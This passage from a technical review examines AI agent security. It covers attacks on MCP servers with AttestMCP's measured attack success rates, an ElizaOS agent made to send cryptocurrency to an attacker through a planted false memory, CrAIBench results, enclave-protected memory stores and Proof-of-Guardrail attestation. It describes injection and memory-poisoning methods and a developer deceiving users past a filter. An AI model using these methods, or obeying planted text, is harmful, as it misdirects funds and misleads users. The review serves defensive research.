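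Names don't identify a server either. Two servers can offer tools with the same name, and the name a server reports for itself doesn't have to be unique, so an impostor can pose as the booking service. Maloyan and Namiot examined 127 installation guides to see how hostile servers might reach users. They ranked lookalike package names as the most common route (34%), followed by compromised software dependencies (28%). In 73% of the guides, the instructions were to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity.

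### Three weaknesses

Maloyan and Namiot studied the specification as it stood in December 2024. When a server connected, it declared its capabilities, which are the protocol features it used, but clients couldn't verify the declaration. A server that had declared only readable files could later use other features, because the protocol didn't require clients to enforce the declaration. Even a truthful declaration reveals little about the harm a server could do, because the capabilities are very broad. "Tools", for example, covers both a weather lookup and a bank transfer.

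The second weakness involves sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the agent's model to generate text, such as a document summary. The server supplied the prompt and could mark it as a message from the user, in which case the model received it in the same format as the user's own words. Maloyan and Namiot checked three applications, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found that none showed users which messages came from a server. Developers could have labelled these messages themselves, but Maloyan and Namiot argue that the protocol should require it.

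Agents also connect to several servers at once, and the results all go into one context window with no record of where each came from. An instruction hidden in one server's reply can therefore make the agent call another server, and data from the second can flow back to the first. The maintainers similarly write in their blog post that the risk depends on the combination of tools in a session. They cite a demonstration in which a malicious calendar entry became dangerous because the agent also had a tool for running code.

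Separating the servers completely would prevent some useful work. For example, an agent may need to read a settings file through one server before querying a database through another. Maloyan and Namiot accept this and want the user to decide when data may pass between servers.

### The 847 attack scenarios

To measure how much MCP itself contributes, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, with servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus one deliberately hostile server. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools through direct function calls, keeping the attack text and prompting the same and matching the network delay.

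| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | Not applicable |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a rise of 23–41%, is in percentage points and leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points for retrieved content. The relative increases are larger, with manipulated replies succeeding almost twice as often with MCP and attacks that spread between servers about three times as often.

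Maloyan and Namiot attribute the increases to MCP's architecture, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. An agent that calls functions directly usually also puts all their results in one context window, so mixing outputs can't by itself explain why attacks spread more easily through MCP. The overall comparison also includes sampling attacks on the MCP side, which have no counterpart without MCP.

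Connecting more servers raised the attack success rate from 47.8% with a single hostile server to 78.3% with one hostile server among five. All three models are now old, and the newer models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested resisted planted instructions much better, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### AttestMCP's messages and checks

AttestMCP adds a certificate for each server and an authentication block for each message. The certificate gives the server's identifier, its permitted capabilities, the issuer, the start and end dates, and the issuer's signature. Under the proposal, companies that make agent software, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains, would issue certificates and recognise one another's. Commercial developers would have to prove control of an internet domain, and open-source developers control of the account that publishes the package.

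When a message arrives, the client goes through these checks:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature and the dates, and confirms that the issuer has not revoked the certificate. The proposed rules allow four hours for an emergency revocation, for example after someone takes over a developer's account.
2. It compares the server's request with the capabilities on the certificate. A server certified only for tools couldn't use sampling.
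3. It recomputes the message's authentication code, HMAC(k, message), where k is a secret key that the client and server share. Anyone who alters the message without knowing k will produce a mismatch.
4. It rejects a message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a recent nonce, which prevents replay.
5. It labels any sampling request with the server's name, and asks the user before information from one server goes to another.

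The client also remembers which servers have presented certificates and warns the user if any of them later connects without one. For servers that have never had a certificate, the client can warn the user, ask for confirmation or refuse to connect. Warning is the default while developers adopt the system.

Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how the two sides agree on k, and the certificate printed in their paper contains no key for the server. Anyone can copy a certificate, so it identifies a server only if the server also proves that it holds a key tied to that certificate. In the enclave exchange, the public key inside the processor's signed statement provides that link.

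A shared key also means that a saved message wouldn't prove to an outsider what the server had sent, because the client could have computed the same authentication code itself.

The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message before the client had stored the certificate and 2.4 milliseconds afterward. Both delays are short compared with the time a model call takes.

### How far the attacks fell

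With AttestMCP, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The rate fell to 18.4% for injection in retrieved content, 14.2% for manipulated replies, 11.3% for sampling attacks and 8.7% for attacks between servers.

The last of these figures doesn't match the extension's default setting. In a separate test, Maloyan and Namiot compared three ways of handling data that moves between servers.

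| Movement between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| After the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user by default, which corresponds to 31.7%, but the reported result matches that for blocking all movement. A user who wants that level of protection would probably have to accept that the agent fails on more than a third of its tasks. Adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ask first reduced the rate only to 47.2%.

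The overall figures also don't match the results for each attack type. Any mix of the four types that averages 52.8% without AttestMCP would average at least 13.7% with it, so 12.4% can't come from the same mix. The discrepancy is small compared with the reported drop, but the exact number deserves little weight.

Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read every approval request carefully, though they acknowledge that users may approve requests out of habit. They didn't test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP, and they haven't formally verified the protocol.

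### A certificate is not hardware attestation

Despite its name, AttestMCP doesn't use hardware attestation. A company signs the certificate, and no processor measures the server's code or signs a statement about it. Forough and colleagues call AttestMCP "TEE-backed" in a summary table in their survey, but in their discussion they treat enclave attestation as something developers could combine with it, and list the attestation of MCP servers as an unsolved problem. The original design supports the second description.

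A certificate identifies the party responsible for a server but, unlike a measurement, does not identify the code the server is running. The sample certificate lasts a year, and the developer could replace the server's code many times in that period without invalidating the certificate. An intruder who took over the server could use its key and pass every check until the issuer revoked the certificate. The operator of the server's machine could still read the requests and any credentials in them.

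Running the server in an enclave would address the operator's access and let the client check the code, if the developer published an expected measurement. Omega includes such a check in its design but doesn't test it. But a booking server often just passes requests to another system. If the practice keeps its appointments in an ordinary database elsewhere, attestation of the booking server proves nothing about that database or the people who can read it.

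Authentication also doesn't make content true or safe. A genuine mail server would deliver the EchoLeak email with a valid certificate and a correct authentication code. A genuine booking service could report that a slot is free when it isn't. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to harmful content from legitimate sources, a problem they consider impossible to fix in the protocol. Policy rules on individual calls, like Omega's, would still have to limit what the agent does next.

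### MCP since the July 2026 revision

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, listing gaps that developers need to close before using MCP in security-critical settings. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that these include weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited audit logs. A major revision of MCP followed on July 28 and affects these three weaknesses to very different degrees.

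Sampling has changed the most. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log, servers can no longer send requests to the client on their own initiative. They can request generated text only in response to a call from the client, so the client can identify which server and call each prompt came from. The client must still preserve that information when it passes the prompt to the model.

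The maintainers have also deprecated sampling, mainly because of its complexity and low adoption (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*), so new software shouldn't adopt it. Existing software can keep using it for at least twelve months after the July release, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

The revision removed the opening exchange in which servers declared their capabilities. Every server must still report its capabilities and identity on request, but these reports remain unverified by any outside party.

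The authorization rules reduce the damage an impostor can cause. Because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) ties each token to one server, a fake booking server can't use the token it receives at the real one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to other services. Before exchanging a login code for a token, the client must check the issuer's identity if the response includes it. This helps prevent a malicious login service from obtaining a code that a legitimate one issued.

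These rules are optional, and they cover only servers reached over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through a local pipe should instead take credentials from their environment, where other scripts may be able to read them.

The problem of mixed server outputs is still largely unsolved. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, which could help a client detect when a session contains both private data and untrusted text. However, a dishonest server could mislabel its output, and the maintainers advise developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls when they need a guarantee.

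Message signing is only a proposal outside the core protocol. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) suggests signing each message and protecting the integrity of tool definitions, which could help a client detect tool descriptions altered after the user approved them.

The next release of MCP is due on March 30, 2027. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, gives priority to separate identities for agents and to tokens that work only with a matching key, so that copying a token isn't enough to use it. Both would help servers recognise the agents that call them, but no item on the roadmap would let an agent verify the code a server is running.

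## ElizaOS: false memories in agents that control money

A genuine server can return a false answer, which an agent may save and act on weeks later. If the saved fact decides where money goes, the harm can be immediate. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that post on social media and trade cryptocurrency. They planted a false record through one service, and the agent later sent funds to the wrong address through another.

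### Four kinds of memory

Suppose an agent pays a user's rent from a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent's short-term memory is its context window, which normally lasts only as long as the task.

The software around the model also saves conversations in a database and copies parts of them into the context window for later tasks. The model itself doesn't change between tasks, so this is how the agent remembers the landlord's address.

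A searchable document store holds larger collections, such as contracts and old emails. It is usually a vector database, which represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers called an embedding. The software converts a question into an embedding too, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. These passages are probably relevant, but they may still be false.

The fourth kind is the key-value cache, which saves the model from processing the whole conversation again for each new word. Someone who obtains the cache may be able to reconstruct the conversation, even though the cache isn't readable text.

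### From a Discord message to a payment on X

ElizaOS keeps wallet keys away from the model, much as a credential broker does. The model outputs a transfer request, and a separate plugin signs the transfer with the key. According to Patlan and colleagues, bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in assets.

The team first connected an agent to an X account and a wallet. A stranger replied on X asking for a transfer, and the agent sent 0.001 ether on a test network. When the team repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real money. The agent misused the wallet's key on a stranger's behalf without the key ever leaking.

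Labelling outside text as data, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, stopped this simple attack but not an attack through memory. ElizaOS kept the conversations of all its users, on every platform, in one database, and loaded parts of this history into the context window for later requests. A message on Discord added a false record to the database, although the agent's visible reply was harmless. When someone on X later asked for a transfer on a test network, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address instead of the requested one.

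Patlan and colleagues write the agent's context at time t as cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ), where pₜ is the user's prompt, dₜ is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and hₜ is the saved history. Ordinary prompt injection changes pₜ or dₜ for one task. If the agent saves the planted text, it becomes part of hₜ₊₁ and later histories, so filtering new inputs doesn't remove it.

The history was shared by design, because online groups use these agents to recall past decisions and debates, and many people need to be able to add to that record. According to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*, ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded that suitable access control can reduce the risk, while Patlan maintained that the attack can defeat defences based on users' roles. Patlan's objection is convincing for rules about who may request a transfer, because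 in this attack an authorised user makes the request and the false memory changes only the destination. Rules about who may write to the history would help more.

### How often models followed false memories

To measure the problem more widely, the team built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks include transfers, trades and votes in online organisations. In one task, the agent must withdraw as much ether as the user last deposited. Software checks the resulting state of the simulated accounts, so the scoring doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

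Four models attempted the 135 multi-step tasks, which came with 564 attacks. The team delivered the same core text either as a prompt injection in a tool's result or as a retrieved memory. They also tested three system prompts, of which one was ordinary, one warned about risky memories, and one required the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table pools the published counts, and its first two result columns average over the three prompts.

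| Model | Prompt injection succeeded | False memory succeeded | False memory succeeded, confirmation required | Tasks completed without attack, confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 82% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% | 48% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 55% | 40% | 75% |

Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly every prompt injection but followed 75% of the false memories with the ordinary prompt and 51% with the warning. Requiring confirmation reduced the rate further, partly because the agents did less overall. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 90% of its tasks with the ordinary prompt but only 19% when it had to ask first. These figures also don't capture a weakness in confirmation. According to Princeton University's account of the study, the agent would ask for permission but offer the attacker's address as the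 default.

The gap between the two attacks may come partly from where the malicious text appeared. In the published example, the false memory is in a message with the user's role, whereas the prompt injections arrived in tool results, which models have more reason to distrust. A framework that presented memories as outside data might resist false memories better.

CrAIBench also inserts the false memory straight into the context window, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker can get an entry saved and later retrieved. Other work suggests this can be easy. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and injected its entries 98.2% of the time. Some attacks are less practical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one of them needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

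All four models are now old, but newer research still finds the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a range of open and closed models and found that poisoning worked across different memory systems. Defences that check entries before saving them worked much less well against attacks more complex than a single false entry, such as those that combined several entries or stayed dormant until a particular situation arose.

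### Filters, training and payment rules

Patlan and colleagues also tested three programs that detect prompt injections, with GPT-4o as the agent. The best, PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the malicious memories. Another, DataSentinel, barely reduced the attacks and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that these programs scan for commands, while a false memory resembles a record of something the agent has already agreed to.

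Further training worked far better than a security prompt. The team trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 harmless tasks, then tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, or about two of the 121 attacks. A security prompt without the training lowered it only to 55.4%. When there was no attack, the trained model completed slightly more tasks than it had before the training.

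The model was trained on attacks similar to those in the test, and the researchers didn't test it on the multi-step tasks or against an attacker who adapted to it. The result shows that a model can learn to resist this type of false memory, but it's weaker evidence that the model would resist a new type.

A list of approved addresses kept outside the model, like the account list that ScopeGate checks, would block the transfer whatever the agent's memory contained. Patlan and colleagues consider this inconvenient for people who often pay new addresses, and an attacker who can edit the list can defeat it. An agent that pays rent has few payees, so a fixed list would suit it.

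### What iExec's enclave would protect

On May 28, 2025, iExec, a company that sells confidential computing services, announced that ElizaOS agents could run wholly inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. iExec's *ElizaOS AI Agents Now Run in Full Confidentiality* claims that the agent's memory, model and logic are "inaccessible even to privileged system processes". The setup is optional, and ElizaOS's *TEE Integration* tells developers that most agents don't need an enclave.

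The public code is a proof of concept that posts on X in the voice of an invented character. iExec's *ElizaOS Confidential Agent iApp* describes TDX as "currently an experimental environment". It explains how to encrypt the character file and supply the account's password as a secret, but not how to keep memories between runs or detect an old copy. Neither the announcement nor this document reports a security test.

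If the enclave works as iExec claims, its value depends on what an attacker wants to do to the agent's memory.

TDX should stop the operator from reading conversations while they are in the virtual machine's memory. It doesn't protect data on a GPU unless the GPU has its own confidential mode.

The LeftoverLocals flaw let one GPU user reconstruct another's conversation. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) traced the leak to the GPU's local memory, a small working area on the chip. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. On one AMD card running a model with seven billion parameters, about 181 megabytes leaked per query. The key-value cache normally sits in the GPU's main memory, not its local memory, although Forough and colleagues describe the leaked data as remains of that cache. AMD rated the flaw medium severity. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company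 created a mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears its registers between them.

In an early version of their study, Patlan and colleagues directly changed an agent's stored history, and a transfer on a test network went to the attacker. The enclave should prevent such changes to data in its own memory, but ElizaOS stores its history in an external database by default. If that database remains outside the enclave, the agent needs a way to detect changes to each record.

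An enclave doesn't by itself prevent rollback, in which someone replaces the database with an old copy. Encrypting the database doesn't prevent it either, because the old copy still decrypts correctly.

The Discord message carrying the false memory would enter the enclave as ordinary input, like the EchoLeak email. The agent would save the false memory, and the hardware would then protect it from the operator along with the genuine ones. iExec's *What Makes AI Agents Truly Secure?* calls the company's agent "tamper-proof". That may be true against an operator who tries to edit the program, but a stranger could still alter the agent's memory by sending it a message.

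### A three-entry log in AgentStore

Omega, the confidential cloud runtime, keeps an application's long-term memory in an encrypted log called AgentStore. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* how the log detects alteration and rollback. Before an entry leaves the enclave for the disk, Omega gives it the next value of a trusted counter, which can only increase. Omega then applies authenticated encryption, which hides the content and reveals any later change.

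Schematically, entry i is eᵢ = Encₖ(i ‖ mᵢ), where mᵢ is the memory, K is a key that the operator doesn't have, and ‖ joins the number to the memory. Suppose the rent-paying agent has saved three entries:

| Number | Memory | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may pay the gym | The user gave permission |
| 2 | The landlord has a new payment address | A stranger's message made this false claim |
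| 3 | The agent may no longer pay the gym | The user withdrew permission |

The operator now replaces the disk with a copy made before the third entry. Both remaining entries are unchanged and decrypt correctly. But the latest number on the disk is 2, while the trusted counter is at 3, so Omega can detect that an entry is missing. The operator can't create a new entry without the key, and a copy of entry 2 won't fill the gap because its encrypted content still carries the number 2.

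This check works only if the operator can't reset the counter. If the counter were on the same disk as the log, the operator could restore old copies of both. The check also doesn't recover the missing entry, so the agent should stop paying the gym until the user confirms the current permissions.

Now suppose the operator restores the full log. The entries are numbered 1 to 3, the counter matches, and all three decrypt. AgentStore accepts the false address for the landlord as valid because the agent itself saved it and nobody has changed it since. The next rent payment could go to the stranger unless a payment rule blocks it.

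### Searching a protected store

A log is easy to protect because the agent adds entries in order. Searching thousands of documents is harder to protect because the enclave usually can't hold them all and has to fetch some from outside storage. *MemTrust* (2026) proposes doing the sensitive work, such as creating embeddings, searching and checking access rights, inside attested enclaves and storing encrypted data outside. The user either holds the master key or relies on an enclave that obtains it through attestation.

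Even when records are encrypted, the operator can see which ones the enclave fetches. If the agent reads the same group of records whenever the user mentions an illness, the pattern could reveal something about what those records contain. A technique called oblivious RAM hides this pattern, but it requires a fixed number of reads, and the number an agent needs often varies because one record leads it to another.

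*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by keeping a small map of people, events and their connections inside the enclave. The agent follows those connections there, and reads from the disk only in a fixed pattern. On synthetic personal data, Opal was 13 percentage points more accurate than search by meaning alone. It also handled 33 times as many requests as a secure baseline, at about one-nineteenth of the infrastructure cost. A major AI provider is considering it for millions of users.

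*V3DB* (2026) checks searches without an enclave. The server publishes a cryptographic commitment to one version of the database and can later prove that a search returned the correct results for that version. This would expose a server that left out a document that belonged in the results. However, the server runs the search, so the method doesn't hide the documents from the server's operator. It also doesn't prevent a correct search from returning a planted document.

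### Separating users

In ElizaOS, one user's message could affect another's payment because the two users shared a message history. Consumer services usually keep each user's memories separate. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps different users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering each search by user ID.

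Such filters have to work on every route to the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service with 164 searches that it should have refused, and 43.9% of them leaked records. Requests for a specific record, made with a key covering the whole customer account, exposed the record in all 164 cases. In a separate test, the service correctly recorded who had written each entry, but this didn't prevent the wrong agent from reading the entries.

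The missing check can go in several places. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked leaks from a shared store: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking ownership after retrieval. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter design that gives each user a separate context and memory.

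Separating users' memories would have stopped the Discord message from affecting another user's transfer, but it would also have removed the group memory that ElizaOS's users wanted. It also wouldn't protect a user whose own agent reads a malicious web page and saves a false claim from it.

### Recording where a memory came from

The agent in the rent example would be safer if entry 2 included its provenance, a record of where the claim came from. A policy engine could then refuse to pay an address that came only from a stranger's message. CaMeL tracks sources this way during one task, but with long-term memory, provenance must also be stored between tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that existing systems mostly trace how an agent uses a memory in the current run, and don't recover the memory's earlier history.

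*MemLineage* (2026) uses signatures to identify who or what wrote each memory entry, and checks an entry's ancestry before allowing sensitive tool calls. The program that hosts the agent holds the signing keys, so anyone who controls that program could forge an entry's origin. An enclave could protect those keys from the operator.

Agents can also erase a memory's origin by accident. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a malicious web page in its own words and saves the summary, which then looks like the agent's own conclusion. The paper proposes that a trusted monitor record the original source and keep that source's limits attached through every rewrite. It also criticises MemLineage for never letting an agent act on information from an untrusted source, even when the information is legitimate, such as a landlord's real change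 of address sent in an ordinary email.

A memory can be false even when its labels are complete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that individually supported facts can combine into a claim that none of them justifies. If a user's landlord is called Ana, and a different Ana sends a genuine message containing a payment address, an agent might save that address as the landlord's. The rent would then go to the wrong person even though both sources were authentic.

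## Proof-of-Guardrail: checking someone else's agent

The owner of a rent-paying agent can choose how it stores memories and which payment rules it follows, but someone who asks a stranger's agent for advice has no such control and often knows only what the developer says about it. The developer may say that the agent runs behind a guardrail, a filter that checks answers or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule.

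Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with an invented investment assistant. Its maker, the company ALICE, advertises fact-checked and unbiased answers. But ALICE has switched off the fact checker and used a hidden system prompt to instruct the model to promote ALICE's shares. A user who asks whether to buy them gets an enthusiastic yes, with no sign that the fact checker is off.

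Publishing the whole agent would expose the deception, but developers treat system prompts as trade secrets. An outside auditor could inspect the agent in private, but agents work across many platforms and no single auditor has everyone's trust. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that the developer publish the filter, keep the agent private, and use an enclave to prove that the filter ran.

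In Proof-of-Guardrail, the untrusted party is the developer, who wrote the agent and rents the machine, not the cloud company that operates it. Jin and colleagues assume the developer can read the question and the answer, because the conversation usually passes through the developer's account, so the user isn't trying to keep either one secret from the developer.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

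The developer puts the filter inside a wrapper, a public program that handles all of the agent's input and output. The enclave loads the wrapper first, and the platform records the wrapper's measurement, m. The developer then sends the private agent into the running enclave, so m doesn't cover the agent.

Let A be the agent, g the filter and x the user's question. The wrapper runs the agent behind the filter to produce a response r = g(x, A). It then computes d = Hash(x, r), which is a commitment to the exchange: changing a single character of the question or the answer would change d. The platform signs a statement containing m and d, and the wrapper returns it with the answer. The user can check the statement offline:

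1. The signature must lead back to the platform's root certificate. This rules out a statement that the developer made up or altered.
2. The value of m must match the published wrapper. This rules out a wrapper from which the developer removed the filter, or in which the developer weakened it.
3. The value of d must match a hash that the user computes from the question and the answer. This rules out an answer that the developer changed after filtering, or a genuine answer to a different question.

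The third check depends on the second because a wrapper could be written to commit to any text. The user can read the public code and see that this one commits to the filtered answer. None of the checks tests A, because m would be the same whether the wrapper ran an honest adviser or a share promoter.

The user can compute the expected m from the wrapper's source code or from an image that the developer released. A match doesn't show that the filter is any good. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to trust the community's judgement of a filter's quality rather than judge it from the code themselves.

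### The Telegram demonstration

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. The agent ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which Amazon's hypervisor isolates from the rest of the rented server and from the customer renting it. The hypervisor also measures the code, and the signature traces back to Amazon's root certificate. Users therefore have to trust Amazon, which is reasonable when the party being checked is Amazon's customer but would be a poor choice for a user who wanted to hide data from Amazon itself.

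Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a local proxy, which applied the filter to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The researchers tried two filters. Llama Guard 3-8B, a model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki, an open-source fact checker, extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence.

In a sample conversation on Telegram, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token, and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary stating that the enclave is verified. The evidence for that claim is the full signed document, which the proxy attaches when the user sends a special command. The summary itself is not evidence, because the model wrote it and any chatbot could write the same words.

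This version left the question out of the commitment, so d covered only the answer. A signed "yes, that's safe" could then be shown with a question the agent never received. The investment answer is harder to misuse this way because it repeats the amount and the token's name. The user also has to check the signed text itself. In the printed example, the answer in the chat begins differently from the text in the attestation, perhaps because the researchers edited the conversation for print, so a hash of the visible message wouldn't match.

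### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. These results show that they implemented the checks correctly. The simulations did not include attempts to get a bad answer past an unmodified filter.

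The enclave slowed each part of the process by 25–38%, which the researchers attribute to encryption and network proxies. The table gives mean times in milliseconds.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 421 | 547 | 29.7% |
| Response, conversation test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 27.8% |
| Response, factual questions | 1,930 | 2,408 | 24.8% |

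Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The percentages are rough because the times varied widely. The 2,828-millisecond average, for example, had a standard deviation of 1,663. The fact checker, Loki, took 16 seconds even on an ordinary server, so a user would notice its delay far more than the enclave's.

The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest suitable ordinary one. That is about $138 for a 30-day month instead of $7.50, excluding model calls. Most of the difference comes from memory, which has to hold the Nitro Enclave's whole operating system and all its software. This might be expensive for a hobbyist but probably not for a company selling financial advice.

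### A filter can run and still miss

On ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.56. The unsafe content that Llama Guard missed would still come with a valid proof. Loki caught 81% of false answers but also rejected 39% of true ones.

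Developers could use a better filter. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares filters on harmful requests and reports an F1 of 0.54 on ToxicChat for Llama Guard 3-8B and 0.83 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Such scores depend heavily on the test, since Llama Guard scored 0.99 on HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. A developer who quoted only the HarmBench score would be truthful but would give users a poor idea of what the filter catches in conversation.

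These scores also apply only if nobody is trying to fool the filter. In Proof-of-Guardrail the filter has to be public, so a dishonest developer can run a private copy and rewrite the agent's prompt until misleading answers pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that deceives its readers while presenting valid proofs. They didn't measure how easy this would be, but the developer has a clear advantage over an ordinary attacker because the developer writes the agent's instructions and can test them in private.

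Filters also have theoretical limits. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text, and a set of forbidden texts. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass everything else only if the set is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text belongs to it. This is because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. Rules about whether a statement is true, or what a program will do when it runs, are undecidable in general, so a filter that blocks every violation of such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

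The theorem doesn't establish how often a real filter errs, and Amer and colleagues note that perfect filtering is still possible in principle if output length is capped. They also show that a monitoring program can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action the agent attempts and can block it. This favours checking tool calls, as Omega's purchase limit does, over trying to judge whether an answer is safe. Such checks don't help the user of an investment assistant that only gives advice.

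### What the measurement leaves out

In the OpenClaw tests, even the filter's own model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, and also called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The measurement covered the code that made these calls but not the models that answered them. The wrapper can check the outside service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right company. In this setup, the attestation proves that the wrapper asked for a verdict and followed the published steps for handling it, but the user still has to trust the company to run the promised filter model.

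The private agent is another gap because it enters the enclave after the measurement. If it could run commands there, it might bypass the filter and still obtain valid attestations. Jin and colleagues recommend accepting only prompt text from the developer, with no executable code, and fixing any flaws in the wrapper. That restriction is hard to apply to an agent like OpenClaw, which is useful largely because it can run tools. Sahara AI released the system as ClawGuard. Jin describes it in *ClawGuard* as a research prototype whose guarantee assumes that nobody can run arbitrary commands in the enclave. Stronger limits on execution are still future work. Omega's separate privilege levels for the agent and the policy engine would address this problem, but the Omega prototype lacked them.

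Checking the private agent itself requires something other than attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation can prove that a private program ran, but not that the program has any particular property unless the verifier knows the code. The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the private code and publishes a verdict tied to the code's hash.

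*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. An auditing agent reads a private codebase and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. This is enough to learn a good deal about the code's general properties but far too little to copy it.

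Rowstron tested the auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. When the outsider's questions were about a randomly chosen wrong paper, the auditor correctly found that none of the codebases matched. But 18 of the 63 answers to more subjective questions, such as whether the code was production quality, differed from those in the first round, even though the code hadn't changed. Answers to similar questions about an investment assistant, such as whether its prompt is biased, might also change when the question is repeated.

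The test used an emulated enclave and sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so Google could read the code. The code's owner can also plant a prompt injection in the files to get a favourable verdict. The system can't prevent this, but both sides sign a log of every file the auditor reads, so the owner would leave evidence that could support a later legal claim.

### NDAI zones: agents that discuss secrets

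In Rowstron's system, an agent examines a secret for someone who isn't allowed to see it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposed using agents this way in negotiations. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem, which leads inventors to keep quiet and prevents good deals. In an NDAI zone, the inventor and the buyer each send an agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent explains the idea, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes the conversation, whereas a human negotiator couldn't forget the idea.

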